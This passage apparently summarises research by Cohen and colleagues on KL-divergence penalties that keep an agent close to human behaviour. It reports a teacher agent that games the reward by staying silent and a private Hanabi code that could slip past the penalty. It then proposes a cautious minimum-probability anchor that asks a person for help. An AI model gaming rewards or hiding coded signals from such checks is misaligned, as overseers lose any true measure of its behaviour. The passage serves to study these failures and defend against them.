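With 20 nats of total divergence, the teacher learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing either, because an empty reply counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent added little. In longer conversations with the same total divergence, the teacher was silent at least as often, even though the average divergence per word was lower. An average per action can therefore make an agent look closer to people than it is. Cohen and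 colleagues acknowledge that the experiment supports only part of the theory, since Mixtral is not the idealized learner and the high reward for silence is not what makes it simple.

A private code in Hanabi could get past the penalty in the same way, if it is simple and the clone has seen too few similar positions to rule it out. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious anchor, which keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give a strange hint 20%, 1% and 0%, the anchor gives it 0%. As long as one of the models is correct, an agent is at least as close to the person as to this anchor. The anchor's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Asking for help is hard in the middle of a Hanabi game, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to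 compute such an anchor efficiently.
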